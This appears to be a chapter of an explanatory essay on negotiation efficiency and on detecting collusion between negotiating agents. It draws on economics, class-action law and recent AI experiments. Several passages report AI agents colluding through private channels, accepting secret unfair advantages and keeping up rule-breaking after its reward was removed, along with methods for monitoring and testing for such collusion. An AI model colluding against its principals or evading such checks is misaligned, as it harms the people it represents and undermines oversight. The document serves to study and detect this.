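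In this equilibrium the two sides trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the owner's. That excludes 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair still gets 84% of the possible gain, an average of $14.06 out of $16.67. No other procedure does better in this case without an outside subsidy. If two agents had written the prices, each would have been serving its principal as well as it could.

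Some negotiations can still be efficient despite the theorem. If the owner's value is certainly below $50 and the buyer's is certainly above it, they can always trade at $50. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can limit the loss to half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and finds that efficient trade is possible if their preferences don't depend too strongly on private information. Another version of the paper lists other ways around the theorem, such as markets with many traders, or an outsider who can cover a deficit when the expected gains are large.

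### Judging a deal before and after the facts come out

The failed sale of the mixer looks like a mistake to anyone who knows both values, but neither side knew both. Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983) distinguishes between judging a decision rule before anyone has private information (ex ante), when each person knows only their own (interim), and when everyone has all the information (ex post).

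A deal can help both principals by the ex ante standard but hurt one of them by the interim standard. Suppose two bakeries worry that one of their ovens will break down next month. Today, both might welcome a rule that whoever has a working oven must bake for the other at cost. Once one breaks, the owner of the working oven would rather charge full price.

In the mixer case, the sealed prices gave the highest average gains of any available procedure, although one of the sales they prevented would have been worth $20. Holmström and Myerson therefore compare a procedure only with others that people would have reason to follow honestly, not with one that works only if everyone reveals their limits.

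The shared shortfall is an ex post measure, since it uses both principals' figures. A shortfall of 15 means that each principal missed a gain of 15, but not that the agents could have found a safe way to get it. In the equipment case, the buyer's agent may have feared that showing how much early delivery mattered would lead the supplier to charge far more for it. Whether that fear justified stopping at deal A depends on what the agent knew at the time.

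### How much AI agents miss

Recent experiments measure how much value AI agents miss when no one has offered them a bribe to betray their principals. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 160 pairs of AI agents negotiate job offers and supplier contracts. Each contract had five issues with five options each, and each agent saw only its own side's scores. On some issues the two sides had different priorities and could trade concessions, and on one issue they wanted the same option. Because there were only 3,125 possible contracts, they could calculate exactly which were Pareto-efficient.

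The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and in 76.6% of deals the agents missed the option that both sides wanted.

For comparison, Li and colleagues considered every contract that both sides would have accepted. Of these, 1.1% were efficient and 24.8% included the option both sides wanted, and the average loss of joint value was 24.1%. The agents therefore did slightly better than chance on joint value and no better on the other two measures.

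The agents were bad at working out what the other side wanted. Asked after the talks to name the other side's top priority, they were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Secrecy was not the main problem, since agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of the joint value and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

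The models also tended to assume that others shared their priorities. Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a model that hadn't taken part, and changed only the model's priorities. It named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they were the reverse. An agent with this habit will miss trades like the one in deal B, which depend on the two sides wanting different things.

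*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found much less waste. In 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself over how many units a buyer would order and what it would pay. On average they missed 4.56% of the largest possible joint profit. Poor terms accounted for 2.89 percentage points, failed talks for 1.11, and deals in which one side lost money for 0.56. The three flagship models missed only 1.11%, all through poor terms, while the three cheapest missed 8.98%. When profits were also discounted for each extra round of bargaining, the average loss was 33.8%.

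Part of the loss in that study may come from the kind of concealment that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When demand was high, the best order was 80 units, but the average order was 74.3. A buyer that pretends demand is low may get a lower price, but it has to order less to be convincing. Some agents' written reasoning shows them doing this, although the shortfall could also come from miscalculation.

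In *PieArena*, pairs of business students negotiating a job offer captured 87.4% of the largest possible gain over no deal. When 13 AI models each negotiated the same case with a copy of themselves, their averages ranged from 75.4% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 96.0% for GPT-5. Adding steps that made each model track the other side's interests and plan its next move raised the range to between 86.0% and 97.0%. Poor arithmetic explains only some of the differences. In the benchmark's other negotiations, o4-mini-high calculated its payoffs correctly 95.8% of the time, yet it captured only 78.0% of the possible gain in the job-offer case.

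| Experiment | Terms to settle | What an agent knew about the other side's values | Joint value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five issues with five options each | What it could infer from the talks | 20.5% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Quantity and payment | Everything, except that sellers didn't know demand | 4.56% (flagship models 1.11%) |
| *PieArena*, AI models without added steps | Salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms | What it could infer from the talks | 4.0% to 24.6%, depending on the model |
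| *PieArena*, business students | The same | The same | 12.6% |

The supply-chain agents had an easier task than the agents in the other two experiments, who had to get several terms right at once without knowing the other side's scores. Payment only divides the profit, so the joint profit depended on the quantity alone, and a small error in quantity reduced it little. By the study's profit formula, ordering 70 units when 80 was best would have reduced it by about 5%.

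The experiments also measure loss differently. *PieArena* subtracts the value of both sides' best alternatives before calculating a percentage, while Li and colleagues appear to use the whole joint score. Suppose a deal gives the principals 90 of a possible 120, and no deal would have given them 70. The loss is 25% of the whole score, but 60% of the 50 points they could have gained by making a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes failed talks in its average, and the other two count only signed deals. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.7% uses the strictest measure, which counts a contract one option away from efficiency as a failure, the same as a terrible one.

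Losses also vary by model. GPT-5 lost 4.0% on a case where Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 24.6%. The newest models in *PieArena* and the supply-chain study date from late 2025, and Li and colleagues do not name the models they used, so current models may well lose less.

### Inefficient deals as evidence of collusion

Like a leaked limit, an inefficient deal is weak evidence of collusion if loyal agents often sign one too. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pairs of agents collude, and colluding pairs always sign an inefficient deal. If the 950 loyal pairs negotiate like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, about 943 of them will sign inefficient deals too. Colluders then account for 50 of the 993 inefficient deals, or about 5.03%, so learning that a deal is inefficient barely raises a principal's estimate of the chance of collusion from the initial 5%.

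Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of collusion after seeing an inefficient deal = odds before × (share of colluding pairs who sign one ÷ share of loyal pairs who do)

Here the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.993, or about 1.007. If loyal pairs signed inefficient deals only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 10, and colluders would account for 50 of 145 inefficient deals, or 34%.

The size of the shortfall in a single deal is only weak evidence of collusion. Suppose the shared shortfalls of loyal pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, and a colluding pair's clause adds 2. A shortfall of 17 is then only about 1.08 times as likely from a colluding pair as from a loyal one, so seeing it raises the chance of collusion from 5% to 5.4%.

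A company that uses the same AI model for thousands of purchases can do better by averaging the shortfall across deals. Over 100 deals, the average for loyal pairs would usually fall between 14 and 16, so an average of 17 would stand out. The company would need a comparison group of pairs that it knows to be loyal and that negotiated equally difficult deals. Even then, it would learn only that something was wrong, and would need evidence about the agents themselves to find the cause.

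### Asking a third party to look for a better deal

A principal can't calculate the shared shortfall alone because it needs the other side's figures. In 1985, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a way around this problem, called post-settlement settlement. After signing a deal, both sides tell a neutral third party in confidence what they want. The third party looks for a deal both would prefer and offers it to them. If either refuses, the signed deal stands.

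Neither side can end up with less than it already has, so both can be more open than they were during the talks. If the agents had signed deal C, the third party could propose deal B, which is worth 17 more to each principal. Both would still gain if it proposed B at any price within 17 of the original.

The principals have to judge the third party's proposals themselves, as they do with a mediator during the talks. If the agents judged the proposals instead, the third party might propose deal B with the agents' clause included. Each principal would gain 15 and be pleased, and the agents would keep their side benefit.

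A neutral third party doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose the signed deal, A, is worth 50 to the buyer and 40 to the supplier, a better deal is worth 120 in total, and the third party divides any gain equally. If both sides are honest, the buyer ends up with 65 and the supplier with 55. If the supplier claims that A is worth 50 to it, the third party sees a gain of only 20 and sets the price so that each side gets 60, which leaves the supplier 5 better off for lying. If both sides overstate the value of A by 20, their claims add up to 130, so the third party concludes that no deal could beat A, and each side misses out on a gain of 15.

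The prospect of a second round can also create the same moral hazard as a safe Pareto improvement, because an agent who expects a third party to improve the terms has less reason to look for trades. Asking for a second round could reveal that a principal is unhappy with the deal, unless the principals agreed before the talks that they would always ask for one.

### Comparing deals without revealing preferences

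The third party doesn't need to know what each deal is worth to the principals. It can draw up a list of alternative contracts, ask each principal to mark in secret the ones it prefers to the signed deal, and announce only those that both marked.

| Alternative | Does the buyer prefer it to C? | Does the supplier prefer it to C? | Does the third party announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
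| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |

The principals learn that they could both do better with A or B, and a second round of marking would lead them to B. Neither has given a figure, so they don't need a common scale. Some information still leaks, because the supplier marked D and E and can work out that the buyer rejected them. The buyer can't tell what the supplier thought of either. The list shows whether a shared shortfall exists, but not how large it is.

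Cryptography can replace the third party. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Later work extended this to other calculations, so two computers can find the contracts that appear on both lists without either seeing the other's list. But cryptography can't stop a principal from lying about which deals it would accept. A supplier that wants a better price than deal B offers can leave B unmarked and hope the buyer will accept something else.

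Someone also has to think of the alternative deals. AI agents make this easier, since a firm can run the same negotiation many times, as Anthropic did with its market, and add each result to the list of alternatives. But copies of one model may keep missing the same trade. Where the contract has standard terms, a program can list every combination, as Li and colleagues did with their 3,125 contracts. They recommend that anyone running such agents compare deals with the other possible agreements instead of counting how many negotiations end in a deal, because a user who reads the transcript won't see the loss.

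The agents' clause is much easier to find than deal B. The third party can list versions of the signed contract, each with one clause removed. For deal C, one of these versions is deal A, and both principals would mark it. Neither would have to reveal a price or a priority, or know that early delivery could be traded for a long contract.

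## Evidence of why the agents made the deal they made

Suppose the buyer and the supplier learn that they would both have been better off without the clause that prolongs their agents' engagements. They still don't know whether the agents wrote it for the extra income or because they thought the contract needed their supervision, and the remedy depends on which it was.

### What the agents gained

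A side benefit gives an agent a motive to collude. Mergers are good for studying this because American companies have to publish what their chief executives own and earn, and share prices show roughly what each deal was worth to shareholders. The chief executive of the company being bought (the target) often negotiates for its shareholders, and the buyer can offer him a job, a board seat or cash.

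In *What's In It For Me?* (2002, journal version 2004), Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack examined 311 American mergers announced between 1995 and 1997, and had enough data on 239 of the chief executives for their statistical estimates. The median executive gained between $4 million and $5 million from the deal. The gains on executives' own shares and options were harmless, because these rose in value only if the other shareholders also got a good price. The conflict of interest came from special bonuses, jobs with the buyer and increases in golden parachutes, which are payments to executives who lose their posts in a takeover.

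Executives who did not become officers of the buyer negotiated about $5 million more in cash than those who did, which suggests that jobs and cash were substitutes. The target's shareholders tended to get a lower premium (the amount by which the offer exceeds the earlier share price) when their chief executive received a special bonus, a management post or a seat on the buyer's board. Wulf, discussing an earlier draft, called the evidence on premiums weak.

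Owning shares does little to stop an executive from making this trade. The median target was worth $386 million, and the median premium was 30.4%, or about $117 million. The median executive owned 0.8% of the shares and had options on another 1.1%. An executive with those holdings who gave up half the premium would lose only about $1.1 million on them, so a $5 million payment would more than make up for it. (This calculation uses Hartzell and colleagues' medians but is not theirs.)

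Hartzell and colleagues offer two other explanations for the payments. One is that the cash makes up for what executives lose when they give up well-paid jobs. The other is that payments help good mergers happen, since an executive who would lose his job might otherwise block a deal that his shareholders want. American Home Products and Monsanto called off a merger after their managers disagreed about pay and positions, and the two companies lost $14 billion in combined market value in a day. Hartzell and colleagues studied only completed mergers, so they can't tell how many would have collapsed without the payments.

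*Do CEOs of Target Firms Trade Power for Premium?* (Wulf, 2000), a draft of a paper published in 2004, looked at 40 "mergers of equals" from 1991 to 1999, in which each company's shareholders got about half of the merged company's shares and its directors got about half of the board seats. Wulf compared these with similar mergers in which the two sides had unequal board seats, measuring how far share prices moved on the news beyond what the wider market would explain.

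The target's shareholders did worse in the mergers of equals and the buyer's shareholders did better, while the combined gain was about the same in both groups of mergers. The target's shareholders also did worse when the agreement gave the target's directors at least half of the board seats or specified the next chief executive or chairman. So these mergers resemble deal D more than deal C. The target's executives may have accepted a worse deal for their own shareholders than they could have got, but there is no sign that the buyer's shareholders lost anything, so this would not be collusion against both principals.

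Wulf acknowledges that companies that choose this kind of merger may differ from the rest. The targets were larger and had performed worse, and their chief executives were younger and owned less stock. A struggling company might have sold for a low price even with a loyal negotiator. Wulf tried to correct for these differences by matching the two groups on several characteristics and using further statistical methods, but does not claim to have ruled out other explanations.

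*Are Acquisition Premiums Lower Because of Target CEOs' Conflicts of Interest?* reports the conflicting result that premiums were no lower when the buyer kept the target's chief executive. Buyers were more likely to keep an executive who had skills and knowledge that their own managers lacked. Shareholders got less when their chief executive was at retirement age, whether or not the buyer kept him, apparently because those companies were worth less to a buyer. A job offer can therefore be a reward for accepting a low price, or a sign that the buyer wants someone who knows how to run the company.

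The order of events can help distinguish a search for joint gains from collusion. Hartzell and colleagues cite a lawyer's remark that many buyers could not begin talks until the target's managers had a signed agreement on their own pay. A buyer who has just promised an executive $5 million has reason to expect him to be flexible on price. If the executive receives the offer only after settling the price, it is less likely to have influenced him. A principal can require its agent to wait, but an agent who expects a job may be as accommodating as one who has already been promised one.

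In deal C, the agents' gain from the clause shows only that a selfish motive was possible. Seeing no gain would also prove little, since a favour can arrive a year after the contract. A company that uses AI agents for many purchases can look for a pattern. If one maker's agents agree to renew that maker's subscription far more often than other agents do, the company has a reason to investigate, even if each renewal looks sensible.

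### What judges ask about class-action settlements

American courts have long had to decide whether negotiators served the people they represented. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The class's lawyers act for thousands of people who never hired them and each have too little at stake to watch them. The defendant wants to end the claims cheaply, and the lawyers want a fee. Both can get what they want if the class receives little, and once they have agreed, neither has a reason to point out the settlement's faults.

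For this reason, a class settlement in a federal court takes effect only if a judge approves it. Under Rule 23(e)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge must consider whether

- the lawyers and the people who brought the suit have represented the class adequately
- the two sides negotiated at arm's length, as opponents who each look after their own interests
- the class gets adequate relief, given the costs, risks and delay of a trial and appeal, the way the relief will reach people, the lawyers' fees and any side agreements
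- the settlement treats class members fairly in relation to one another.

The first two points concern the process and the other two concern the outcome. A judge needs both, because lawyers can argue for months and still reach a poor settlement, or agree on a fair one in an afternoon.

Weighing relief against the cost and risk of a trial is a version of comparing a deal with the best alternative. Suppose a class claims $10 million, has a 30% chance of winning and would spend $1 million on the trial. Going to trial is then worth

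0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2

or $2 million. A settlement of $2.5 million is better, although it is only a quarter of the claim. If the chance of winning were 50%, a trial would be worth $4 million and the same settlement would be a bad one. The judge has to estimate those odds with the help of lawyers on both sides who now want the settlement approved, and who therefore have reason to make the class's case look weak. Class members may object, and a judge must approve any payment to an objector for dropping an objection, since otherwise the lawyers could buy the objector's silence.

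The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, listed three warning signs of collusion in *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011). Buyers had sued the makers of wireless headsets for failing to warn them about hearing loss. The makers agreed to publish warnings and to give $100,000 to non-profit organisations. They also agreed to pay up to $800,000 to the class's lawyers and $12,000 to the people who had brought the suit. The other buyers got no money. The settlement showed all three signs:

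1. The lawyers received far more than their share of the money, or did well while the class received none.
2. The defendant promised not to contest the lawyers' fee up to an agreed sum, which it would pay separately from anything for the class. Lawyers call this a "clear sailing" agreement.
3. Any part of the fee that the judge disallowed would go back to the defendant instead of to the class.

A defendant normally cares about the total it pays, not who receives it, so a promise not to contest the fee suggests that the defendant got something in return, perhaps a cheaper settlement. The third term protects the fee. If the judge had cut it from $800,000 to $300,000, the other $500,000 would have gone back to the headset makers and not to the class, so class members had little reason to challenge the fee.

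The appeals court set aside the approval and told the lower court to examine the settlement and the fee more closely, but it did not conclude that the lawyers had colluded. The two sides had used a neutral mediator, which the court counted in their favour but did not consider enough to rule out collusion.

These signs can appear in an honest settlement. If the claims are weak, the class may deserve very little even if its lawyers have spent many hours on the case. Lawyers who want to collude can also learn these signs and take their benefit in some other form. The judge can see the fee because it is part of the settlement, but a promise of future work from the defendant may not be written down anywhere.

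Class settlements also differ from the equipment case because one principal, the defendant, is usually pleased with the result. Judges therefore protect only the class, while deal C hurts both sides. But judges usefully look for terms that make sense only as a favour between negotiators. In the equipment case, one such term would be a promise by each agent not to question the other's continued employment.

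### Scoring how the agents worked

Researchers who test AI agents can record and score every step the agents take, as Microsoft Research did in SocialReasoning-Bench (2026). In one of its two kinds of task, an assistant works with another person's agent to arrange a meeting for its user. In the other, a buyer's agent haggles with a seller over the price of one product. The same model always plays the other side and makes the first proposal, and the agents have up to ten rounds.

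Microsoft Research gave each agent two scores from 0 to 1. "Outcome optimality" measures how much of the available value the agent won, from 0 for the other side's best result within the bargaining range to 1 for its own principal's best result. "Due diligence" measures how often the agent acted as a reasonable agent would at that point, as defined by a fixed set of rules. The reasonable agent gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours its principal, and concedes only when it has run out of better options. Splitting each score at 0.5 gives four categories.

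| | Diligence below 0.5 | Diligence 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or more | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

An agent's diligence helps explain its deal, because a diligent agent that gets a poor result probably lacks skill. Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of the calendar tasks. In the price negotiations, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were ineffective about 90% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was negligent 95% of the time. Explicit instructions to consult every source and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the price negotiations, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

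A principal who treated negligence as a sign of disloyalty would have suspected GPT-4.1 in nearly every purchase, although nobody had bribed it. Its negligence may have come from the eagerness to agree that Hua and colleagues attribute to training. A principal can also mistake a disloyal agent for a loyal one because it seems diligent. The union and company negotiators who staged three nights of refusal before settling at 4% would have looked very diligent.

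The two scores don't measure joint gains, because Microsoft Research's tasks have none. In the calendar tasks, the other person's preferences are the inverse of the user's. If the user rates three free slots at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the other person might rate them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Moving from any slot to another helps one person and hurts the other, so every slot is Pareto-efficient and the shared shortfall is always zero. The same is true of bargaining over price alone. Two agents therefore can't collude against both principals in these tasks, though an agent can still do badly for its own.

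Applying the outcome score to the equipment case shows what changes when joint gains exist. Suppose the price can move freely, so that the buyer's best deal gives the buyer 90 and the supplier 30, and the supplier's best deal gives the buyer 40 and the supplier 80. (Strictly, each figure should be slightly inside the bargaining range.) This gives the following scores.

| Deal | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent | Sum |
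|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

If preferences are exact opposites, the two scores always add up to 1. A sum below 1 means the agents wasted some value, so scoring both agents is more informative than scoring one. But the sum barely distinguishes deal A from deal C, and on these scores the agents behind both deals would count as either negligent or ineffective.

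The diligence score might even penalise agents for finding deal B. To find it, the buyer's agent could offer a long contract in his first message and ask for early delivery in return. A reasonable agent in Microsoft Research's sense would not concede contract length until it had tried for something better, so this offer would probably count as a mistake. If both agents held out on both issues until the last round and then split the difference, they could score well on diligence and still end up with deal A. This is an extrapolation, since Microsoft Research did not use the score in negotiations over several issues.

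Another option is to check whether the conversation explains the result, without prescribing how the agents should talk. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a paper on everyday coordination, rewards agents for a plan that fits both people's private circumstances and checks that what the agents said supports it. It doesn't reward asking questions, because the other person may volunteer the important fact or the agent may already know it.

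A principal could check a contract in a similar way by looking in the transcript for the reason behind each term. Early delivery in deal B has a reason if the buyer's agent said that the buyer needed the machines soon. The transcript would contain no reason for the clause in deal C unless one of the agents made one up.

### Running the negotiation again with one thing changed

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat a negotiation without remembering the first one. A company can therefore rerun the negotiation from the same starting conditions as often as it likes, changing one thing each time. If the deal changes too, the company has learned something about why the agents made the original one.

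The table gives the expected result of each change if the suspected cause is the real one. It assumes that a replacement agent is loyal and as skilled as the one it replaces. This scheme is not from the literature.

| Change | The agents colluded on deal C | The supplier promised the buyer's agent a job for deal D | Loyal agents searched badly and signed deal A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the buyer's agent | Clause disappears | Buyer gets a better price | No change |
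| Replace the supplier's agent | Clause disappears | No change | No change |
| Remove the side benefits | Clause disappears | Buyer gets a better price | No change |
| Use more skilful agents with the same incentives | Clause stays, other terms may improve | Price still favours the supplier | They find deal B |

Collusion needs both agents, so replacing either one ends it. A company that replaces its own agent and sees the clause disappear therefore can't conclude that only its agent was at fault.

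The deals also vary from run to run even when nothing is changed, so the company has to compare averages here too. With the figures used earlier for loyal pairs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 2.2 after ten runs of each version, which is more than the 2 that the clause adds. After a hundred runs of each, it is about 0.7. The company would need fewer runs if it counted how often the clause appears, but it would have to know which clause to look for.

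In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues made comparisons of this kind with teams of AI agents that were supposed to cooperate. The agents divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings, or moved patients and supplies through hospitals. Each task had one objective for the whole team. If *F*(*x*) is how well the team does with result *x*, a group within it colludes to degree Δ when

*F*(normal result) − *F*(observed result) ≥ Δ

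In principle the first term is the best possible result. In practice Nakamura and colleagues use what the team achieves in normal operation, so an ordinary failure to find the best plan doesn't count as collusion. This is close to comparing a deal with what loyal agents would have signed by default, except that you can observe the default by running the team again.

In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues compared teams in which everyone used one shared channel with otherwise identical teams in which two agents, picked at random, also had a private channel. Nobody told those two to collude. The researchers ran ten matched pairs of runs for each of 19 models. A separate model read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. They also measured how far each agent fell short of the best it could have done individually, given everyone else's choices. The pair's advantage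 is how much smaller its shortfall was than its teammates'.

With the private channel, the average rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change could have been due to chance. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude in their messages but often don't act on the plan. GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Its advantage rose by 2.18 in 50 matched runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30), although they chose this model because it had already shown a large effect.

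A transcript can show two agents discussing a clause that they never put in the contract. That isn't collusion against the principals, since the deal is no worse for them, but it would be a good reason not to use those agents again. An innocent transcript doesn't guarantee an innocent deal either. Without instructions to collude, the pair's advantage rose at least slightly in 11 of the 19 models, but the rating of their messages rose by a full point in only two models. Some of those 11 rises must be noise, since the average rise was not statistically reliable.

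The rating was reasonable. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the judge model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. A more serious problem is that a private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues could not separate the effects. A third version, with an extra channel that everyone could read, would help separate them. The study also did not measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested, which might make them behave better than usual.

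Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept an unfair advantage they were free to refuse. They offered 12 models a private channel or a private strategic hint in a competitive game, describing each as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted both at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools in neutral words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time.

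They also removed the instruction to maximise points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. So a model's willingness to collude can depend on its incentive in one situation but not in a similar one. Wording matters when testing a negotiating agent because the agent may refuse a clause that the test describes as a betrayal of the principal, then accept it in a real negotiation where the other side calls it "continuity of support".

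Changing the incentive can mislead for another reason. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents review each other's work. The agents were instructed to reject work without full evidence, but the reward favoured accepting it, and the task made full evidence impossible to provide. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work against the instructions, Cahyono saved the pair's history and restarted from it several times, with one change each time. The experiment used three models, 45 saved histories and 1,325 runs.

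| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward and told the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Stopped the reward and replaced one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopped the reward and erased both agents' memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of rounds in which both agents broke the rule. That share was zero for pairs that never had a reward. The reward had caused the behaviour, but removing it from experienced agents made little difference in two of the three models. If a company removes a side benefit from agents with a long shared history and the clause survives, the company could be badly wrong to conclude that the benefit had nothing to do with the clause. It should run the comparison with agents that have no memory of earlier deals.

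Replacing one agent ended the joint behaviour because the newcomer followed the rule, but the agent that stayed went on breaking it in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. When the reward continued, many of the new pairs soon began colluding. When it became possible to provide full evidence, experienced agents immediately started rejecting deliberately faulty work almost every time. Cahyono studied one kind of task and only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded rounds, so other agents may give up the habit more easily.

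### How far these experiments resemble a negotiation

A team has one objective, so anything that lowers its result is a fault. But two principals have partly opposed interests, so a buyer's agent who insists on a lower price is doing his job. The nearest equivalent to the team's objective is the total value to both principals. That total is correctly 4 lower for deal C than for deal A, but like the shared shortfall, it misses deal D.

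Some of the machinery does carry over. Nakamura and colleagues describe a partly disloyal agent as one that tries to maximise

(1 − λ) × team's objective + λ × hidden objective

where λ runs from 0 for complete loyalty to 1 for none. In the equipment case, the team's objective could be the principals' total and the hidden objective the agents' combined income. Moving from A to C lowers the first from 90 to 86 and raises the second from 2 to 6, so an agent would prefer C once λ is above one half. An agent's choices over many runs could then show roughly how much weight it puts on its own side benefits.

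The pair in *Colosseum* gains at the expense of teammates who are present and can object or compete. In a two-sided negotiation, only the two agents take part and the people who lose are absent, which probably makes collusion easier. Negotiating agents also already talk privately, so adding a private channel would change nothing. The comparable test is to tell the agents in half of the runs that both principals will read every message, and see whether the clause appears less often.

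The other two experiments are further from bargaining. Zeng and Rudzicz's players have no principals, and Cahyono's agents have the same task and the same operator. None of the three experiments gives a side benefit to agents who represent opposing principals. The equipment case could be used for an experiment that does. Two AI agents would negotiate it a hundred times with instructions that reward the clause and a hundred times without that reward, each time with no memory of the other runs. The experimenters would set both principals' values in advance, so they could count how often the clause appeared and, separately, how often the agents found the trade between early delivery and a long contract.
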